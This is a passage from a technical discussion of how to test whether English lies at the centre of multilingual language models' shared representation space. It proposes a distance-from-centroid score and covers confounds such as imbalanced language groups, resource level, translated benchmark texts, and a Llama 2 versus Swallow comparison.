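Ng's average similarities can't show whether English is closer to the centre than other languages either. In the additive picture, u(l) is the offset of language l from the centre (the overall mean), and a² is the average of |u(l)|² over all L languages. The average squared distance between two language means is 2a²L/(L − 1), which depends only on a² and L. If a² is 1, all eight languages could lie at a distance of 1 from the centre, or English could lie at 0.4 and the other seven at about 1.06, and the average squared distance between languages would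 be the same.

The premise about training is uncertain too. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) found that two Qwen models solved mathematics problems about as well or better when they wrote their reasoning in Chinese instead of English. This suggests that their training data included a lot of Chinese, but not that it included more Chinese than English. LLM-jp shows that a model can also favour different languages for different outputs. Ng acknowledges that a "distance-from-centroid analysis" is still to be done.

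### Measuring distance from the centre

On a balanced grid, the calculation is simple. Researchers compute each language mean at every layer, average these means to find the centre, and measure each language's distance |u(l)| from it. The average squared distance from language l to the others is:

L(|u(l)|² + a²) / (L − 1)

Dividing this by the average over all pairs of languages gives a score that is easier to interpret:

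score(l) = (|u(l)|² + a²) / 2a²

A language at a typical distance from the centre scores 1, and one exactly at the centre scores 0.5, the lowest possible value. In the uneven example, English scores 0.58 and the other languages score 1.06. If the other languages cluster around English in the middle layers, English's score should approach 0.5 there.

The same calculation is necessary for every language, not just English. Tezuka and Inoue treat English as the core of the shared space, so their distances to English cannot test that assumption. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) comes closer to testing it by comparing each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the remaining languages. Chinese and Russian were more similar to English than Japanese and Telugu were. Swahili had weak similarity to English but relatively high similarity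 to other languages, which is hard to explain if English is the core of the shared space.

As in PCA plots, a group of languages can look central just because it is the largest. Suppose six European languages lie at 0 on an axis and two East Asian languages lie at 4. The overall mean is 1, so the European languages score 0.67 and the East Asian ones score 2. With equal numbers from each group, every language would score 1. Researchers should balance language families and repeat the calculation with each language left out, because one outlier can shift the centre enough to change the scores. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) repeatedly identified Hindi as an outlier in this way.

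English could also look central because the model handles it well. In the translation model that Mathewson studied, the differences between pairs of concepts aligned more closely with the cross-language average in well-resourced languages (0.89) than in other languages (0.80). The test should therefore compare English with other well-resourced languages, such as French and German.

The English originals in FLORES could also look central because the other versions were translated from them. If each translator departs from the English in a slightly different way, the average of the translations will tend to lie near the English version. This is another reason to repeat the analysis on texts first written in other languages.

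Llama 2 and Swallow would make a good first comparison because Swallow is Llama 2 with additional Japanese training. If the centre depends on the training text, Japanese should be closer to it in Swallow than in Llama 2 when both are tested on the same sentences and languages. If English stayed central in both models even on sentences first written in Japanese, the training mix would be a less likely explanation, although Swallow could also have kept the arrangement it inherited from Llama 2. LLM-jp could help separate these explanations because it learned from equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start.
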